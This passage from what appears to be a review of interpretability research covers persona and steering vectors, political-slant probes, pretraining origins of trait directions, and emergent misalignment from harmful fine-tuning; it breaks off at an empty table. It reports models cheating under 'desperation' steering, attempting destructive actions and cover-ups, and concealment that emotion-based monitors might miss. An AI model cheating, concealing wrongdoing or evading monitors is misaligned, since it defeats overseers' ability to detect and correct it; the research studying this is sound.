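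A linear account would predict some of these failures. Some pairs are close to opposites, such as optimistic and somber, so their vectors may partly cancel. Adding two vectors of equal length at right angles also moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding either alone, which may take it out of the range in which the model writes sensibly. Repeating the test at lower strengths would help to separate these explanations.

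Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of when two traits can combine. They work with the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Their theorem says that a model can express two traits together if the cosine between their directions is zero or positive, given a suitable coefficient. If the cosine is negative, no coefficient fully produces both. The proof rests on an assumption about how a small change δ affects the trait's score g:

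g(h + δ) = g(h) + a (δ · μ) + error, where the error is at most L‖δ‖²

The score changes in proportion to how far δ moves the activation along the trait's direction μ, with an error that shrinks quickly as the move gets smaller. Any smooth function behaves this way near a single point, but Ma and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the same μ works at every typical activation, whatever the conversation is about. That assumption is close to the claim under dispute, so their theorem can't be evidence for the claim.

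### Writing styles

Many stylistic traits are easy to recognise, and safety training has little reason to block them. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors for 36 styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned the layer and strength for each style and required the text to stay coherent.

Even so, steerability varied widely by style. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and all-caps emphasis were among the ten most steerable styles in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, third-person perspective and conditional expressions were among the ten least steerable in both. For other styles, the results depended on the model, with steering working well for emojis in Qwen and for onomatopoeia in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen's output more often became incoherent,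 while Llama's more often lacked the target style.

The method may explain part of this pattern. The researchers average activations over every token of an answer and then add the same vector at every token. This suits formality, which affects the whole text, better than rhyme, which depends mostly on the last word of each line. A model could represent rhyme along a direction that matters only at certain positions, and this procedure would probably miss it.

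Subbiah and colleagues also took vectors they had extracted and tuned on short general questions and applied them to writing emails and summaries. Many had much weaker effects there, especially in summaries, though the effect of the tweet-style vector was stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because a different judge scored the emails and summaries on a different scale. Combining up to four vectors at once weakened the styles and made the text less coherent with all four combination methods they tried.

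These results suggest that a style vector does not work equally well in every task. They are weaker evidence against linear representation itself, since a vector derived from one set of questions may contain features of those questions as well as the style.

### Political perspective

The best evidence that a perspective can be read linearly from a model's activations comes from American politics, where researchers can test against independent numerical measures. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three 7-billion-parameter chat models to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They compared the models' activations with the politicians' scores on DW-NOMINATE, a liberal-to-conservative scale calculated from voting records.

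The researchers trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head, rather than on the residual stream. Attention heads are components that collect information from earlier tokens, and each transformer layer contains several. For politicians held out of training, the ranking from the best probe in each model had a correlation of about 0.85 with their true order.

They then ran two checks that few persona studies include. First, they tried a more flexible, non-linear probe, which made almost no difference to the correlation: 0.855 against 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.872 against 0.861 in Vicuna, and 0.838 against 0.846 in Mistral. Second, they shuffled the scores among the politicians. The correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes were not flexible enough to fit any set of labels.

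A probe could still succeed if the models had memorised the politicians' published scores. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without further training, to prompts that asked for statements from 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human analysts' ratings of the outlets' political slant, which makes memorised scores an unlikely explanation. But both tests depend on well-known names, so they show more about how a model represents a named source than about how it represents an argument.

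Steering the models along these directions worked less well than reading slant from them. The researchers steered the models as they wrote statements on nine policy issues, changing 64 to 96 heads at once. The correlation between steering strength and the slant of the text was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and it worked better when the researchers changed more heads. Changes from the middle layers onward had almost no effect, although Vicuna's most accurate probe was in layer 24 of 32, so a direction can be easy to read in a layer where changing it does very little.

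The single axis may also partly reflect the focus on American politics, where politicians' votes mostly fall along one scale. A probe trained on that scale can find only one axis. Kim and colleagues caution that a single axis may describe politics poorly in less polarised countries.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a similar direction in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A trained probe at layer 18 scored a Republican tweet higher than a Democratic one 94.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a simple difference in means at the same layer. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions.

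The gap alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the trained probe is also a single direction. Suppose the two parties differ by the same amount on two coordinates, but the second coordinate also varies a lot with the tweet's topic. A difference in means weights both coordinates equally, while a trained probe learns to rely on the first, so the probe does much better even though one direction is enough. The same problem could affect persona vectors, most of which are differences in means, and make some traits look harder to read than they are.

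Tam's steering results are better evidence for further dimensions. After she removed the direction, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. Removing one direction at one layer evidently did not eliminate all the partisan content. The rest may have been in other directions, or later layers may have rebuilt it. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) examined a liberal–conservative axis in eight newer models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and found that its relation to concepts such as "good" changes with the persona assigned in the prompt.

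### Which models and traits researchers have tested

| Work | Chat models | Traits covered | Main measure of behaviour or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | 275 roles, 240 traits | Judge models, with one check against a human |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b | 53 traits | gpt-oss-20b as judge |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 writing styles | GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o as judges |
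| Kim and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | Liberal to conservative | Voting records, media ratings, and GPT-4o checked against ten people |
| Tam | Llama 3.1 8B | Partisanship | Party of each tweet's author |

All the models in the table have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and come from a few families. They are not all independent, since Vicuna, for instance, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Many narrower studies use a single model, such as *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracts a vector for altruism from Qwen 2.5-7B.

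The choice of traits probably makes the method look more general than it is. Researchers choose traits that people have words for and that a model can act out on request, and they often discard answers that don't show the trait. They would be unlikely to include a disposition that has no name or that appears only over a long task.

The reliance on judge models is another weakness. In the 53-trait audit, gpt-oss-20b scored both its own answers and Qwen's. Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with those of GPT-4.1-mini on three traits and found similar trends, but did not check the other 50. They also did not compare their vectors with random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model in any direction. The political results have stronger measurements because they use votes and party membership rather than a language model's scores.

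### Closed frontier models

None of the models in the table is among the most capable today. Lu and colleagues note that theirs are also dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and had no reasoning training. The researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Reasoning could matter because a model that writes out its thoughts may change course, as gpt-oss-20b sometimes did when Zeng and colleagues steered it toward "evil".

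Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the leading closed models on their own. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise an AI's character, notes that no public interface gives access to Claude's activations, so a direct test would need Anthropic's cooperation. It also argues that Claude could have a real, recognisable character without a compact internal representation of it.

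Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, analyses the model's activations during destructive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, discusses these results together with an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the earlier study, researchers had the model write stories about 171 emotions, found a direction for each, and changed its behaviour by steering along them. These directions differ somewhat from persona traits because they track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a user's or a fictional character's, rather than a lasting state of the model.

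Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with emotion vectors and persona vectors. Positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common, while negative emotion vectors and persona vectors related to rigour, such as "perfectionist", made them less common. This kind of steering therefore works in at least one frontier model.

Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, accepts that the vectors affect behaviour but questions what they represent. Steering toward paranoia, an emotion, has the same effect as steering toward perfectionism, a personality trait. A simpler explanation may be that both put the model in a situation that calls for care. On this view, the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain and whether anyone is watching. The emotion vectors would then work because people describe such situations in emotional language.

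Peiris also cites an experiment on Sonnet 4.5 in which steering toward "desperation" made the model cheat more on tasks without sounding desperate. This is only suggestive, since people can also act out of desperation while sounding calm. A better test would be to measure the emotion vectors while the model conceals something. Anthropic analysed such episodes with sparse autoencoders and found active features for concealment and strategic manipulation, but did not report the emotion readings. If those readings did not change, a monitor using all 171 emotion vectors would miss the concealment.

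## Whether pretraining or chat training produces the directions

Nearly all the experiments described so far used finished chat models, so they can't show when the directions formed. A better test is to extract a direction from a model partway through pretraining and see whether it steers the finished chat model. This requires copies of the model saved during pretraining, which few developers release. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used two open model families that include them, and their study provides the most direct evidence.

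### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released a saved copy, or checkpoint, for roughly every 4 billion tokens of pretraining. The team chose 17 checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens, most of them early in the run, and looked for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

The usual extraction method relies on system prompts, which a base model has not learned to follow, so the researchers replaced them with descriptions of a character called Alex. For "evil", Alex wants to make others suffer in one description and to help them in its counterpart. The researchers turned each question into the start of a sentence, such as one about what Alex would do if he found a neighbour's wallet, and the model continues the text for up to 64 tokens. The judge's filtering and the difference in means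 are unchanged.

They then added each vector to the same checkpoint while it continued 20 new sentences, this time without any description of Alex's character. The added vectors were large, at half the typical length of an activation at that layer for three of the four traits. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could, while the model with the "evil" vector added wrote that Alex killed them.

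Vectors first worked after about 0.22% of pretraining (roughly 13 billion tokens). Text from earlier checkpoints was too poor for the method, so the directions may have formed sooner. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off almost as soon as it appeared, while humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is simple and common in online text, whereas humour takes language skills that the model was still learning. However, they did not measure how often either trait appears in the training data, and humour was easier to steer in their second model.

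The researchers also ran two controls with pushes of the same size. One used random directions, and the other used the same continuations as the real vector but randomly swapped the "trait" and "opposite" labels before subtracting the averages. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of the controls at every checkpoint where the researchers could extract them. For sycophancy, the controls usually lowered the score, while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points out of 100. These controls rule out general disturbance of the model as the explanation, at least in the base checkpoints where the researchers ran them.

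### Steering the chat model with vectors from pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues next used the pretraining vectors to steer OLMo after SFT, after DPO, and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Vectors from the first 100 billion tokens still steered all three versions, and vectors from later in pretraining generally had stronger effects.

This is good evidence for inheritance, partly because the two settings are so different. The vectors came from short passages about a man called Alex, but they changed how an assistant answered users in its own voice. The persona selection model predicts this if the Assistant is one of the characters a base model can already write. A vector might also represent something broader than character, such as cruel content in general. Either way, the chat model responded to a direction that existed before chat training.

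SFT weakened the effect of only the impoliteness vector, which makes sense because the example answers in SFT are polite. The "evil" and sycophancy vectors lost much of their effect after DPO. Reinforcement learning reduced the effects only slightly more.

The "evil" vector had more effect after SFT than before it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to vectors being easier to extract from chat models, but that can't explain the result because every vector in this comparison came from the base model. Perhaps the SFT model gives clearer answers, which makes the trait easier for a judge to detect.

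The drop at DPO also has two possible explanations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret it to mean that the model still represents evil along the same direction but has learned not to act on it. Alternatively, DPO may have moved the representation, so that the old vector no longer fits as well. Researchers could test this by extracting new vectors from the SFT and DPO models and comparing them with the old ones. If a new vector restored the full effect, that would mean the direction had moved.

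The second model, Apertus-8B, is multilingual and has a different training mix. Persona vectors already worked at its earliest available checkpoint, 210 billion tokens (1.4%) into pretraining. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy from early in pretraining also steered the Apertus chat model, and post-training weakened them less than it had in OLMo. Apertus also had preference training, so such training does not always suppress these traits as strongly as it did in OLMo.

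"Evil" was an exception. Apertus had a direction for it early in pretraining, but vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat model. The researchers steered less strongly for evil than for the other two traits, which may have contributed. But vectors from later checkpoints worked better at the same strength, so the age of the vector also mattered.

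### Whether it is the same direction

In OLMo, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Similarity to the final vector then rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. These measurements support a weaker claim than Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that "the same direction persists across all alignment stages".

Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the width of OLMo-3-7B as 4,096, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016. The cosine of 0.3 between the early and final vectors is about 19 times that, but it still means that only 9% (0.3²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

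| Vectors compared | Cosine | Shared squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Two random directions | about 0.016 | about 0.02% |
| Earliest and final vectors for the same trait | about 0.3 | about 9% |
| Final "evil" vectors from different kinds of text | below 0.5 | below 25% |
| Final vectors for the same trait, filtered by different judge models | at least 0.93 | at least 86% |

The comparison with random vectors probably makes the overlap look more impressive than it is. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated differences in means can overlap more than random vectors do. If activations varied evenly in only 100 dimensions, two unrelated vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude. A fairer baseline would be the cosine between two vectors computed with swapped labels, one from each checkpoint.

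The comparison between kinds of text suggests that vectors with a low cosine can still represent the same trait. The researchers extracted "evil" from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues in which he speaks, and from short stories. All three vectors made the model more evil on all three kinds of text, although one of the nine effects was too small to be statistically reliable. Yet the cosine between any two vectors was below 0.5. Noise from the judge probably doesn't explain this, since changing the judge barely moved the vectors. Even a single checkpoint seems to have several usable directions for evil.

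These directions also produce somewhat different kinds of evil. The researchers sorted the steered text using a psychological scheme that distinguishes harm done as a means to an end, in response to a wounded ego, for a cause, or for pleasure (sadism). The dialogue vector produced more harm for a cause and very little sadism. Sadism became more common in the extraction text early in pretraining, so the early and late vectors average over different behaviour.

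An early vector could steer the later model through the part it shares with the final vector, through the remainder, or through both. A push of length 1 along the early vector moves the activation 0.3 along the final vector and about 0.95 at right angles to it. In the chat-model experiment with "evil", the push was 0.55 times the typical activation length, so it moved the activation only about 0.17 times that length along the final vector. Researchers could test the two parts separately by steering with a push of that smaller size along the final vector, then with the early vector after removing the shared part. If only the shared part worked, that would support a single direction that training gradually refined. If the remainder also worked, the trait would have more than one direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not run this test, and they compared the early vectors with those of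 the final base model, not with vectors extracted from the chat model.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

The Assistant Axis is harder to explain as inherited from pretraining than the directions for evil or rudeness, because chat training creates the character that defines it. Lu and colleagues looked for the axis in base models in two ways.

The researchers first repeated their analysis of 275 roles on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The principal components were nearly identical to those of the chat model, which they take as a sign that both sets come from pretraining. To get the base model's activations, they had it read answers that the chat model had written in each role. The result therefore shows that a base model distinguishes a ghost's speech from a consultant's along much the same directions as the chat model does, but not that it uses those directions when it writes as a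 character. Both models also processed the same text, so some of the similarity may come from differences in vocabulary and style between the roles.

In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the Assistant Axis from each model's chat version. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering toward the assistant end made the speaker in these completions more often a therapist, consultant or other supportive professional, and far less often someone with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendlier and kinder. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

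Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful, harmless human characters and that post-training later adds the association with being an AI. The human origin is well supported, but the timing of the AI association is less certain. The speaker of a sentence that begins "My job is to" is normally a person, so a base model completing it might rarely mention AI even if it already had the association. Openings from chatbot conversations would test this better.

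### What transfers and what chat training adds

Steering a base model with a chat model's direction is also weaker evidence of inheritance than steering a chat model with a base model's direction. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of steering for truthfulness and refusal, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They computed the truthfulness direction from simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. The direction was very similar in the base and chat models, and the base model's version could steer the chat model.

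Refusal, by contrast, had dissimilar directions in the base and chat models. The chat model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction did not work well in the chat model. So a direction can influence a base model even when researchers can't extract an equivalent one from that model. The same could be true of the Assistant Axis.

The way researchers extract refusal directions may explain the asymmetry. They subtract average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. A chat model refuses most of the harmful requests, so the difference includes the decision to refuse. A base model rarely refuses anything, so its difference may mostly represent harmful subject matter. If so, the base model could have the components that chat training builds refusal from, but not yet a connection between recognising a harmful request and declining it.

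Du and colleagues found something similar for factual knowledge. They copied activations between a base model and its chat version while the receiving model judged whether statements were true. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

Research on tool use shows in more detail what such a connection might involve. When a chat model acts as an agent, it calls tools by writing their names, for example to check the weather or send an email. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over a few requests for each tool. They then identified the tool for a new request by finding the average most similar to the new activations. Four base models wrote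 the correct tool name 2% to 10% of the time, but this method identified it from their activations 61% to 82% of the time.

A small text encoder that saw only the request did about as well as the readout, at 81%, so the readout alone doesn't show that the base models had chosen a tool. Their activations may just represent the topic. But the averages also transferred between the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, one model's averages kept 78% to 93% of the accuracy the other model got from its own.

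The chat and base versions differed more at the final layer, where moving the activation along a token's output direction raises that token's score. The directions between tools lined up 1.5 to 1.9 times more strongly with the output direction of the target tool's name in chat models than in base models. Steering also worked better in the chat models. When only the beginning of the tool's name had to match, steering succeeded for 83% of tool pairs in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B and 48% in the base version. The gap was smaller at 27 billion parameters, where it succeeded for 100% of pairs in the chat version and 84% in the base version.

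Choosing a tool is not a persona trait, and Wu and colleagues leave open which stage of training builds the mechanism. Still, their results suggest that post-training could make a behaviour more controllable without creating the underlying concept, by strengthening the link between an existing representation and the words the model writes.

Chat training can also make new behaviour depend on persona. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward a compliant persona, and its refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. Restoring the refusal direction in late layers partly reversed the drop, but restoring it in early layers did not. They conclude that the model still computes refusal, and that the persona affects whether the model expresses it. They studied only chat models, so part of this link between persona and refusal might already exist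 in base models.

Zeng and colleagues recovered an "evil" direction in gpt-oss-20b, which shows that post-training had suppressed that trait rather than erased it. The two are easiest to confuse when a chat model won't produce any examples of a trait. The other traits that resisted steering in gpt-oss-20b may not have been suppressed in the same way. Zeng and colleagues did not test the model's base version, so those traits might have been just as hard to steer before post-training.

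The evidence suggests that the directions for the few persona traits researchers have traced come from pretraining, and that post-training changes how readily a model acts on those traits. It does not support the same conclusion for all of a chat model's directions. Refusal is the clearest exception, and in Apertus the "evil" trait formed early but changed a great deal before the chat model was finished.

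### Why training produces linear directions at all

Most theories of why directions form start from next-token prediction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* models text as a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a person is royal or female. The context determines some of these concepts, and the next word reveals the rest. As in Park and colleagues' work, the probability of a word grows with exp(λ · γ) for a context vector λ and a word vector γ.

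Let Δ₁ be the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king", and Δ₂ the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man". The log-odds of "queen" over "king" in a context are then λ · Δ₁. Suppose that, whenever the context leaves gender open, the log-odds of the female word over the male one are the same number for both pairs. Then

λ · Δ₁ = λ · Δ₂, so λ · (Δ₁ − Δ₂) = 0

for every such context. Any difference between Δ₁ and Δ₂ is at right angles to all of these context vectors, so it has no effect on the model's predictions in those contexts. For the purposes of those predictions, the two pairs share one gender direction.

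This assumption holds if gender is independent of every other concept, which is unrealistic for real text. The paper therefore adds an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. Suppose one context settles that the person is female, with vector λ_f, and another that the person is male, with vector λ_m. "King" should have almost no probability in the first context and "queen" almost none in the second. For a word pair with difference Δ, the relevant part of the error is

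exp(−λ_f · Δ) + exp(λ_m · Δ)

Gradient descent can always reduce this further by making Δ longer. As Δ grows, its direction approaches the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. King and queen have the same two contexts as man and woman, so the king-queen and man-woman differences end up pointing the same way, wherever they started. The proof holds the context vectors fixed and covers only this part of the training problem. Linear directions also appeared in simulations with randomly generated dependencies between concepts.

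The theory shows that linear structure can arise without chat training or human labels. But like Park and colleagues' theorems, it covers only concepts that a single word can reveal and only the vectors at the model's output, so it does not directly explain persona directions.

A theory about truth is more relevant to personas because it concerns a property of the whole passage. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A text that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to go on to say the earth is flat. A model that tracks whether a text has been truthful so far can therefore predict the rest better.

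They tested this in a very small transformer. Each training example contained two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with their nationality. With probability ρ both answers were correct, and otherwise both were random. When there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is reduces the average prediction error on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

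Knowing whether an example is true provides an average of 1 bit of information when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even with 99% true examples, the model learned a linear direction for truth. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. When every training example was true, no truth direction appeared.

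The mechanism depends on the model having memorised the facts. The model combines the answer it predicts with the answer in the text, giving them opposite signs, so matching answers largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. The model then rescales its vectors to a standard length, which turns this difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. The model uses the result to lower its confidence in the second answer when the first was wrong.

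Ravfogel and colleagues do not expect large models to use exactly this mechanism, but Llama 3 8B showed the predicted behaviour. The correct answer in a third sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a set of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an event took place, so a true report that a meeting did not happen would count as false. The clustering may partly reflect articles about cancelled or prevented events.

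The same reasoning could apply to a trait such as malice. If a character makes one cruel remark, another becomes more likely, so a model that tracks cruelty will make better predictions. This would explain why the "evil" direction forms so early without any labels. The idea could be tested by pretraining small models on text in which the tone of one sentence doesn't predict the tone of the next, and checking whether the direction still forms.

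Both theories allow linear directions to form after pretraining. SFT also trains a model to predict the next token, so during SFT the model could develop a direction for a distinction that first becomes useful in chat data, such as whether to comply or refuse. DPO and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives, which neither theory directly covers.

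## Whether misalignment has a single direction

Researchers can test how general a misalignment direction is by fine-tuning copies of the same model on different harmful data, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, and comparing the resulting directions. If the directions match, a developer could monitor or remove one direction without knowing what the harmful data looked like. If each dataset produces its own direction, a monitor built from one misaligned model might miss misalignment caused by other data.

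### Why different fine-tunes might converge

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) makes the main case for a single direction. It reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment, which can be used to control misaligned behaviour. Li and colleagues note that in earlier work by Soligo and Turner's group, the directions from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

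This needs explaining, because a model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn this narrow behaviour if training also penalises changes on other topics:

loss = error on the bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other topics

The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the weight of this penalty. In an early version of the experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. With the penalty, a model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This narrow misalignment also has a linear representation, so linearity alone can't explain why models usually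 become broadly misaligned.

Soligo and colleagues favour the explanation that general misalignment is an easier solution to reach and maintain during training. It has a lower error on the training data than the narrow solution and is less sensitive to noise. In the early experiments, it also needed a smaller change to the model, and narrow models became generally misaligned when training continued without the penalty.

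It is less clear why the general solution has a lower error even on medical questions. One reason may be that a narrow model must first recognise that a question is medical, and failing to do so can greatly increase its average error. The error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives each token of the training answer a probability of 50%, for an error of 0.69. A narrow model gives it 60% in 95 cases out of 100, but only 0.1% in the five cases where it fails to recognise the question as medical. Its average error is higher, at 0.83, although it does better in most cases. An objection to this explanation is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another possible explanation is that a model told to be subtly harmful wrote the training answers, so learning that general disposition is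 the simplest way to reproduce them.

On either explanation, fine-tunes converge because the same solution is the easiest to learn from all of their datasets. A model could still be misaligned in other ways, and a dataset that made one of them easier to learn should produce a different direction.

Two further studies look for convergence in other parts of the model. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025) compares the changes that different harmful datasets make to a model's weights. These changes have relatively high cosine similarities and lie in overlapping subspaces. Models made by blending the weights of two fine-tunes remain coherent and broadly misaligned. The blending result is weaker evidence than the overlap, because a blend contains part of each harmful change and might stay misaligned even if the two changes had little in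 common.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examines attention heads in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. The researchers copied the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations toward the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five by this measure in all three fine-tunes. They then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers left the rates at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%.

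The three shared heads are also partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. Transplanting their outputs from one fine-tune to another restored on average 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. However, the replacement and transplant tests used only nine questions, and the answers used to find the directions all came from the medical model. All three datasets also consist of requests for advice followed by harmful replies, so the study can't show whether a model misaligned by other kinds of data would use the same heads.

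### Several features that control misalignment

Sparse autoencoders show more detail than a difference in means because they can split one broad change into several features. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied one to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All nine kinds of training data produced broad misalignment. So did reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has.

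Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They identified which of these became more active after harmful fine-tuning, steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 that increased most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. The change in this one feature's activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before their behavioural test detected any misalignment.

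A feature that becomes active in every misaligned model supports convergence, at least for reading misalignment, but the other nine features are harder to reconcile with a single direction. Many of them concern sarcasm, and their directions are more alike than those of random features without being the same. Their number alone is weak evidence against a single direction, because several overlapping directions could all steer a model by pushing it along one underlying direction. But their effects also differ. Steering with the toxic persona feature produces more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire can produce factual errors. Moving different distances along one direction would not easily explain that difference.

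The fine-tuned models differ in a similar way. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tend to activate the sarcasm features and give more absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice tend to activate a feature for understatement. Models trained on insecure code have the most distinctive feature activations and behaviour. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because they generated the code data differently from the advice.

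Harmful fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one that is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's message. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Suppressing many of the features that can restore good behaviour does little to make the original model misaligned. By contrast, strengthening the misaligned persona features causes misalignment, and suppressing them reduces it. OpenAI proposes that harmful training activates one set of features and suppresses another, protective set. The difference is evidence against misalignment being simply the opposite end of a single assistant direction, since both kinds of feature should then be able to cause misalignment as well as reduce it.

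*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found several features in each of four open-weight models that could make an aligned model misaligned. There were 25 such features among the 126 candidates selected, which were mostly related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or safety. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed almost never made a model misaligned. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features led to three kinds of answer to the same question: a demand for worship, strict rules about gender, and rhetoric meant to rally a crowd.

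The features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign fine-tuned models across the three training subjects. So a feature can produce misalignment even if a particular fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it. Steering toward a safety-related feature sometimes worked better. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%.

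Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer a geometric reason why several harmful features might change together. The theory of superposition holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Suppose fine-tuning pushes an activation by δ along t, the direction of a feature that helps with the training data. Its projection on a harmful feature with direction u then changes by

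δ (t · u)

Fine-tuning that strengthens one feature can also strengthen a harmful feature with a similar direction, even if training didn't target it. If both directions have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.3, a push of 10 along the first raises the harmful feature by 3. Minegishi and colleagues found that the features of datasets that induce misalignment lie closer to harmful features than those of other datasets. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random. On this account, harm can spread without a general misalignment direction, and different datasets should strengthen different mixtures of harmful features.

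### When the training data is code

Li and colleagues tested whether misalignment directions converge outside the advice datasets. They extracted directions from copies of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, using insecure code and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic data as code. In one example, a function takes details of a person's exercise and supplements and applies the same false rule about who can donate blood.

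| Model | Training data behind the two directions | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
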